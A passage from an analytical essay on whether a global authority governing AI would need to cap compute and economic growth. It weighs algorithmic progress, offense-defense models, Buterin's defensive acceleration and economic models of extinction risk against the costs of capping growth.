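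Even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency may not hold as the cap falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. It compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the same period for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35 times a year. An H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under half a minute, so the lower figure is a poor guide to runs near the cap, but it suggests that gains would slow as the permitted runs got smaller.

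The paper also finds that progress comes in jumps. The switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models accounts for 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. A singleton that lowered its compute cap on a steady schedule could fall years behind after one discovery. AI might also speed up these discoveries, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may automate research on algorithms relatively early, since it is intellectual work.

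A count of training operations does not capture every gain in a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that newer methods improve a model's abilities after training by giving it more compute while it works on a problem. Two models trained with the same number of operations could therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how many chips their owners have to run them.

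The cap has to keep falling only if the threat is an AI that reaches a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can design a lethal pathogen or the superintelligence that the draft treaty is meant to prevent. If the threat is a rival whose AI must defeat the singleton's, better algorithms help both sides and leave the ratio of their effective compute unchanged.

### Keeping the limits useful

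A singleton could keep lowering the cap. The draft treaty would allow this, and would let an official make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last up to thirty days. Lowering the cap works well for the first few years, while it affects only data centres. Eventually it would mean supervising everyone's personal computers, which no minimal singleton could do. The American framework took the opposite approach with model weights. It exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so its threshold would have risen as open models improved. That would have kept the rule narrow, but only by no longer trying to control capabilities that had already spread.

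Restricting research would slow the rate at which the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Suppose, as a guess, that a ban cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.2. The compute needed would then take about thirty years to fall by a factor of 243, instead of five. That might be long enough to solve the safety problem that worries Scher and colleagues, but for a singleton that must last indefinitely, the ban would only delay the danger. The ban would not affect most people's wealth or work, but a government that decides what computer scientists may publish and teach is less minimal than it first appears, especially if it has to do so forever.

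Testing models directly would restrict people least. A singleton could let people train models of any size and ban only those with a dangerous ability. But somebody has to build a model before anyone can test it, and by then its weights may have leaked, or it may already be able to do harm. Scher and colleagues point out that if a dangerous model exists, the authorities have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Testing also requires the singleton to know about every model worth testing, and, as with a compute cap, this fails once people can train such models at home. Until then, a compute threshold that only triggers tests, as the EU's does, would be compatible with a minimal singleton.

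The remaining reply is to use the cap to gain time for building defences. Of these replies, only this one could eventually let a singleton drop its limits on compute altogether. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because they expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They are more hopeful about computer networks, which people may eventually be able to secure, though AI systems may learn to attack them before that work is finished. A cap would help with networks because the defenders mainly need time, but it would do little against a weapon that has no practical defence.

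## Whether strong defences remove the need for caps

If a cap on compute mainly delays rivals, a singleton could use the delay to build defences. Under defensive dominance, protecting something takes far fewer resources than attacking it. A rival could then grow very rich without becoming able to overthrow anyone, so the singleton would have no reason to limit the rival's growth.

### How growth shifts the balance

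Growth gives both attackers and defenders more to spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in many kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' spending in the same proportion helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and the defender finds and patches D. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N that still work. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

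| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Working flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

If a system has ten flaws and each side has found only one, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can usually use the one it found. As the defender finds and fixes more of the ten, the attacker has fewer left to use.

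The model also shows how much extra wealth would help a rival. If the defender has patched five of the ten flaws, an attacker must find two flaws to expect one that still works. The attacker must find five if eight are patched, and all ten if nine are patched. If all ten are patched, no budget is large enough.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that developers add no new flaws during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left. If both sides used similar tools and found the same five flaws, the attacker would have no usable flaws instead of 2.5. But if developers added flaws faster than the defender could find them, the defender would never find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions.

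A nearly complete defence may still not be enough. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender patches 99% of them, a rival that finds half of all the flaws can expect to find five that are unpatched, and one might be enough to shut down something vital.

Invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front, needs twice the defender's force to break through at a point, and can fit at most one unit of force there. If each side has two units, the defender spreads them thinly and 1.2 of the attacker's units get through. If each has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. A larger attacking army wouldn't help, because of the limit at each point. But the model covers only a single round of fighting, and a much richer attacker could send one wave after another.

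Missile attacks probably work differently. If every missile faces one interceptor with a 90% chance of stopping it, an attacker who fires ten missiles gets about one through, and one who fires a thousand gets about a hundred through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to stop them all, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. A singleton might therefore have to worry about a rival's missiles even if the rival grew no faster than the singleton, though it could limit missiles without limiting wealth.

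Where growth eventually favours defenders, capping it could do harm. In the software example, a cap that froze both sides at five flaws would keep the attacker at its greatest advantage, while further growth would help the defender.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and makes proposals in four domains:

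| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, and tools that let people live without long supply chains |
| Biological | Cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, and vaccines that people can make locally |
| Computer security | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

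A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove one fact without revealing anything else. A person could prove that she is a citizen of a country, for instance, without revealing which citizen she is.

The biological proposals show how defence could replace control. Suppose each person with a new disease would infect four others on average. If cleaner air cuts that to two, and 60% of people take precautions that stop them from infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. This doesn't require restricting biologists' incomes or watching every laboratory.

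Buterin wants strong defences so that nobody needs a singleton, not so that a singleton can relax its rules. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep a very decentralised government. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that a world where attack is easy faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone becoming its protector and staying in power permanently.

Buterin also doubts that defences would be ready in time if superintelligence were only about five years away. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, and the permit would cover all of the chips or none. This cap would be severe, but it would be brief and apply to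 everyone. He objects to plans in which one country wins the race and then limits another's chips.

He regards these measures as stopgaps. In five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, so lasting protection has to come from the defences.

Partly successful defences could make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In that worst case, deterrence requires heavy arming, and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but shorter and less destructive. If attack started out very easy, a programme to strengthen defences might therefore make things worse before it helped. A singleton could prevent such wars for as long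 as it could enforce its rules on both sides.

### Weapons that leave no time for defence

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the main challenge to relying on defence. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes, no authority can solve the hardest global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could.

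Nick Bostrom's imaginary bomb, made from glass, metal and a battery, shows why defence might fail. People could disperse their cities or live underground, but that would be ruinously expensive. Even a very good defence could fail if enough people attacked. If a thousand people tried to destroy a city and a defence stopped 99% of them, about ten would succeed.

Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that strong defences in some domains can compensate for a domain where attackers have the advantage. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he thinks it's unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. His argument is plausible for armies that need many kinds of equipment to win, but much less plausible for a pathogen that one person can release, since secure computers wouldn't protect anybody from infection.

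It is unclear whether the world is moving towards such weapons. Hanson has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warns against designing policy around extreme but very unlikely cases. His first point is a good reason to doubt claims of a steady trend, but a single discovery could still suddenly increase the danger, as Bostrom fears.

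Past wars give only limited reassurance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that death rates from conflict show no apparent long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. But it points out that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, if an attack is certain to succeed, the victim may surrender before anyone is killed.

### What AI has changed so far

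AI clearly helps both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The teams' automated systems searched commonly used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That was well over half of the planted flaws, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model further investment helps the defender from that point on. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody was attacking the software while the systems worked.

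A patch also protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI's test with Firefox fixes showed that attackers can use an open model to cheaply exploit the delay before users install a patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this delay out of their model by assuming that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Distributing patches faster may help defenders more than finding more flaws.

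There is less evidence in biology. In a randomised trial published in 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. So few people in either group completed the tasks that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

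Defenders have largely fixed at least one weakness that AI exposed. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But a determined attacker may need only one of the remaining 3%, and screening doesn't stop people who can make DNA themselves.

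These results don't show a general advantage for either side. They measure performance on particular tasks, mostly without an opponent who adapts, and none of them tests whether a rival could overthrow a government.

### Defences that also protect the rival

A defence that protects everyone from attack also protects rivals from the singleton. The singleton then could not force its inspectors into a rival's laboratories or punish the rival for refusing them, so it would no longer be a singleton.

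Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the singleton has a 100-to-1 lead over a rival that grows 3 percentage points a year faster, and that an attacker needs δ times the defender's strength to win. The singleton can conquer the rival while its lead is greater than δ, but the rival can't conquer the singleton until it is δ times as strong as the singleton.

| Strength an attacker needs (δ) | Singleton can no longer conquer the rival | Rival can conquer the singleton |
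|---|---|---|
| 1 times the defender's | Year 154 | Year 154 |
| 3 times | Year 117 | Year 190 |
| 10 times | Year 77 | Year 230 |
| 100 times | Immediately | Year 307 |

Stronger defences delay the singleton's defeat, but they also let rivals escape its control sooner. If the defensive advantage δ is 10, the singleton must keep every rival below a tenth of its own strength to control them all. With no defensive advantage, it could tolerate a rival almost as strong as itself. Defences that protect everybody therefore strengthen a singleton's case for growth caps, even though they make everyone else's growth less dangerous.

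How much this matters depends on who has the defences and what they protect.

If only the singleton had strong defences, such as the only reliable missile shield, it would still be a singleton and could let others get rich as long as they couldn't build or buy a shield of their own. It would need to enforce a capability threshold on defensive technology, much as the Tokugawa shoguns restricted castles, but it wouldn't need a general cap on growth.

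This arrangement leaves everyone else exposed to attack, including by the singleton. It would also be hard to maintain in software, because a published patch protects everyone who installs it. The singleton could keep some flaws secret and use them to inspect its subjects' computers, as many governments are thought to do with foreign computers. But if it kept ten flaws secret and a rival had independently found half of all flaws, the rival would on average know five of the ten and could use them to attack the singleton's subjects.

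If every region has strong defences, nobody needs growth caps for protection, because even a very rich region can't conquer its neighbours. But once other regions can afford these defences, there is no singleton either. People who wanted a minimal singleton only to prevent conquest might be happy with this outcome, since the defences would prevent it without a ruler.

Strong defences would, however, deprive people of the singleton's other protections. The singleton couldn't stop a ruler from abusing people inside a well-defended region, which was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting a single enforcer. It also couldn't enforce an agreement to share a scarce resource. An agency that wanted to remain a singleton would have to ban the defences before they spread, or keep others too poor to buy them. A ban would be narrower, but it would deny people protection from criminals and from one another.

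**Defences are strong in some domains and weak in others.** This seems the most likely case, and the result depends on whether the strong defences keep inspectors out. Air filters and vaccines protect a region from disease without stopping anyone from entering its laboratories. If biological defences were strong but regions couldn't resist inspection, a singleton could survive with little need for growth caps and could use narrow thresholds for the remaining dangers.

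The opposite combination, in which a region could keep out armies and hackers but nobody could defend against a new pathogen, would be much worse. The region could build the pathogen in private and threaten everyone with it. The singleton would have to deny the region either the defences or the pathogen. A growth cap would help only if one of them was expensive, and even then, limiting that one directly would restrict people less.

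Some of Buterin's computer security proposals could help with this problem. A region might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its registered chips hadn't trained a forbidden model, without revealing what else they had done. But the proof would cover only registered chips, and nobody could force a region with strong enough defences to register the rest.

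## What growth caps would cost over the long run

A growth cap might protect a singleton where defences and narrow thresholds fail, but the lost growth compounds. After a century, an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 2.7 times as large as if it had grown by 1%, and after two centuries about 7 times as large.

Some restrictions cost far more than others. The table shows how many times richer people would have been with uninterrupted growth of 2% a year:

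| Restriction | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| No growth for ten years, then 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Growth of 1% a year | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Fixed ceiling at today's level | 7.2 | 52 |

A ten-year delay in growth leaves people permanently ten years behind where they would have been. Halving the growth rate puts them further behind every year, so after two centuries they are only as rich as they would have been after one. A fixed ceiling on wealth stops them from getting any richer once they reach it.

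These figures apply to a whole economy. A singleton that capped only its rivals could keep growing, and a limit on each rival's share of the world's wealth need not reduce the total. But a minimal singleton owns little, so capping the level or growth of everyone else's wealth would affect nearly all the world's growth.

### How much extra wealth is worth

Lost output overstates the harm from growth caps if people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) studies how much this affects the risk of human extinction worth taking for faster growth from AI. The same reasoning shows when people should give up growth for safety.

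In Jones's first model, consumption grows at a rate g in each year that people use AI, and each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep using AI as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

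If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, and they should never start using it.

How soon people reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With γ = 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed. For δ = 1%, Jones gets these results:

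| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says that his values for δ are "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with γ.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the wellbeing people would lose under a permanent ceiling on consumption. If average American consumption today is 1 and γ = 2, someone who consumes c has a wellbeing of 7 − 1/c. The average American is therefore at 6 today and can never exceed 7, so if their consumption never rose again, they would lose at most a seventh of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could bring. Someone who consumes half as much starts at 5 and could lose two sevenths, so freezing everyone at their present income would hurt poorer people more. With γ = 1, wellbeing has no upper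 limit, and the loss keeps growing with the consumption that the ceiling prevents.

In Jones's second model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI much more than extra consumption does. The model compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%.

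Longer lives and extinction risk both change how many years people can expect to live, so longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer. A cap that let medicine advance would therefore do much less harm than one that also held back medical research. But a singleton might find it hard to exempt medicine from a cap, because some of the biology that extends lives could also help somebody design a pathogen.

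Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Tom Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extends Jones's model to work out how long people should pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

People could also pay for safety directly. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. In the paper's baseline case, society should spend 15.8% of its output each year for ten years on reducing the risk, even if people place no value on future generations. That result depends on guesses about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

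Even so, a singleton that could buy safety this way would usually do better than one that capped growth. Cutting growth from 2% to 1% leaves an economy 16% smaller after about 17 years than it would have been, and the loss keeps increasing, whereas the spending stops after ten years.

### When slower growth adds to the danger

In Jones's models, people are safe from extinction if they don't use the AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption and distinguishes state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

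Stagnation is dangerous because of state risk, which accumulates the longer civilisation stays in a vulnerable state. If nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens together have a constant 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000.

Slow growth has a similar effect, because civilisation spends longer at each dangerous level of technology. If growth runs at half speed, each level lasts twice as long and contributes at least twice as much risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. Permanently halving the growth rate would cut that to 42% at most, while a ten-year delay would lower the original 65% by only about two thirds of a percentage point.

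Growth can eventually bring safety because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for it. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that increases and later declines as countries get rich. They write the yearly risk as

δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of sacrificing it for safety, and δ̄, α and β are constants. Long-term survival is possible in this model only under certain conditions:

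- β must exceed α, so that people can offset the danger of new technology without consuming less than before.
- γ must exceed 1. Otherwise people want extra consumption so much that the yearly risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.
- Technology must keep growing fast enough. Any constant percentage rate will do, but if technology grows only in proportion to tᵏ, where t is time, k must exceed 5 with the values in the simulation.

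The last condition rules out some caps that sound generous. In this model, if a singleton let technology advance by the same absolute amount each year (k = 1), people would get richer for ever, but a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

The case for caps is stronger for transition risk. If each discovery carries a fixed danger, stopping altogether is safest, but slowing down only postpones the same experiments. Slowing down helps if doing many experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. A singleton that held growth below the safest rate would make people poorer and less safe.

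The model assumes that policy responds sensibly to danger. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can make states pursue dangerous technology however rich they are. This is a serious objection to growth in a world of competing states, but it has less force under a singleton, which could stop the competition and choose safety as it got richer. If so, growth would be safer with a singleton than without one, which weakens the singleton's case for capping growth.

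Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. They study changes in the speed of technology as a whole, so a capability threshold would fit their argument well. The catastrophes in their model end civilisation or do harm as complete and permanent. Replacing one government with another might do neither, so a cap that only kept the singleton in power would not reduce this kind of risk.

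### Delay and permanent ceilings

The most extreme estimate of the loss from delay comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that about 10 billion people could live around each. Humanity then loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

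Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than fast growth. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up only about 1% of the time available. For somebody who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This argument supports a temporary cap that makes the future safer, but it counts against a permanent one. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. A cap that kept humanity at 10 billion people on Earth forever would prevent all but one in 10 trillion of the lives he counts, so it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. A singleton could avoid that loss by capping only its rivals and settling the stars itself, but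 it would then either own nearly everything or have to let the settlers grow rich.

Bostrom's conclusion changes if only people alive today matter. If a cap delayed cures by thirty years, a woman of seventy would probably die before they arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many of his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. Because the paper leaves out future people, it doesn't withdraw his earlier conclusion about them.

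### What a ruler gains from its subjects' growth

A growth cap might harm the singleton as well as its subjects. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compares a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and takes a regular share. The stationary bandit wants people to produce more, so he protects them from other bandits and may even pay for roads. But if he expects to lose power soon, he has reason to take whatever he can.

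A secure singleton would be the extreme case of a "stationary bandit", a ruler who gains from growth because he expects to keep taxing the same people. If it took 5% of output in tax, its revenue after a century would be 2.7 times as large with 2% annual growth as with 1%. This gives it a good reason to avoid caps, but a minimal singleton has less to gain than one that taxes heavily, because it keeps only five cents of each extra dollar. A machine that built everything it needed would have no use for taxes, so it would lack this reason to avoid caps.

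McGuire and Olson (1996) show in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a ruling majority has more to gain from growth than an autocrat who lives only on taxes, because the majority's members also earn market incomes. A democratic world republic might therefore be more reluctant to cap growth than a dictatorship.

The incentive to allow growth works only while the ruler feels safe. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers who fear being replaced may block technology that would make them richer. A singleton considering a cap would presumably fear its rivals.

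### Whether getting rich is a risky act

The philosopher Robert Nozick offers a way to judge such a cap by people's rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that people in a world without a state hire associations to protect them, and that one association becomes dominant. It may forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights by methods that could wrongly punish its clients, but it must compensate the outsiders for the disadvantage. Similarly, Nozick argues that others may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive because he might injure them, but they must compensate him for the trouble of getting around without a car.

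Becoming rich doesn't seem to be a risky act in this sense. Nozick asks why a state may strike first at an enemy that is about to attack, but not at a neighbour that is getting stronger and might attack one day. He suggests that when an act can do harm only if the person later makes another major decision to do wrong, others may prohibit it only if it is part of a plan to do that wrong. Earning a fortune is harmless unless its owner later decides to buy an army. Under Nozick's principle, a singleton could forbid buying the army, and perhaps building a factory to supply it, but not earning the fortune.

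One objection is that the principle is too weak for a world in which one later decision might kill everybody. If so, compensation becomes a problem, because a singleton that paid its rivals in full for their lost growth would give them back the wealth it was trying to deny them. It could instead pay in something harder to turn into weapons, such as medical care. Jones's results suggest that longer lives might be worth more to rich people than the lost consumption. Compensation for a narrow threshold would be much cheaper, since few people lose much from being unable to enrich uranium.

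### Stagnation with nobody outside

A singleton could also set a cap too low and never find out, because it would lack the outside competitors that Bostrom expects to correct a failing state. By contrast, the 1946 limits on German industry rose within two years, partly because they were hurting Germany's trading partners, and Japan learned how far behind it had fallen when American warships arrived.

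Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Regions with different laws could then learn from one another's results. A growth cap would weaken that safeguard, because the most successful region would have to stop at the same limit as the rest, and nobody would see how much richer it could have become.

### How much risk a cap would have to remove

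Jones's second model can also be used to estimate how much extinction risk each restriction would have to remove to be worthwhile. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not his results. They assume that growth would be 2% a year without restrictions, that any extinction would happen immediately, and that the population stays constant. In the discounted columns, welfare counts for 2% less each year, as in his baseline.

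| Restriction | γ = 1, discounted | γ = 1, all years equal | γ = 2, discounted | γ = 2, all years equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year pause | 2.6% | almost 0 | 1.4% | almost 0 |
| 1% growth for ever | 7% | 50% | 2.6% | almost 0 |
| Ceiling at today's level | 14% | 100% | 8% | 14% |

Giving more weight to the distant future makes a pause easier to justify and a permanent ceiling harder to justify. The effect on the case for slower growth depends on γ. With γ = 2, slower growth still brings people close to the upper limit of wellbeing, but later. With γ = 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so people lose half the wellbeing they could have had.

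A cap slows growth from the start, while the danger may be far away. In the earlier example, a rival with a hundredth of the singleton's strength takes about 154 years to catch up. With γ = 2 and discounting, everything after year 154 makes up about 5% of the value of the future. Even if the rival were certain to destroy humanity that year, preventing this would justify halving growth now, but not freezing it. Letting everyone grow for another century and restraining the rival then would sacrifice even less, provided the singleton could still do so.

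The table also leaves out people who would exist only if civilisation expanded. By Bostrom's estimate, a permanent cap that confined humanity to Earth would be worthwhile only if civilisation had less than a one in 10 trillion chance of surviving without it. People who care only about those alive today would not count the loss of those future lives, but many of them would have good reason to refuse even a ten-year pause if it delayed medicine they needed.
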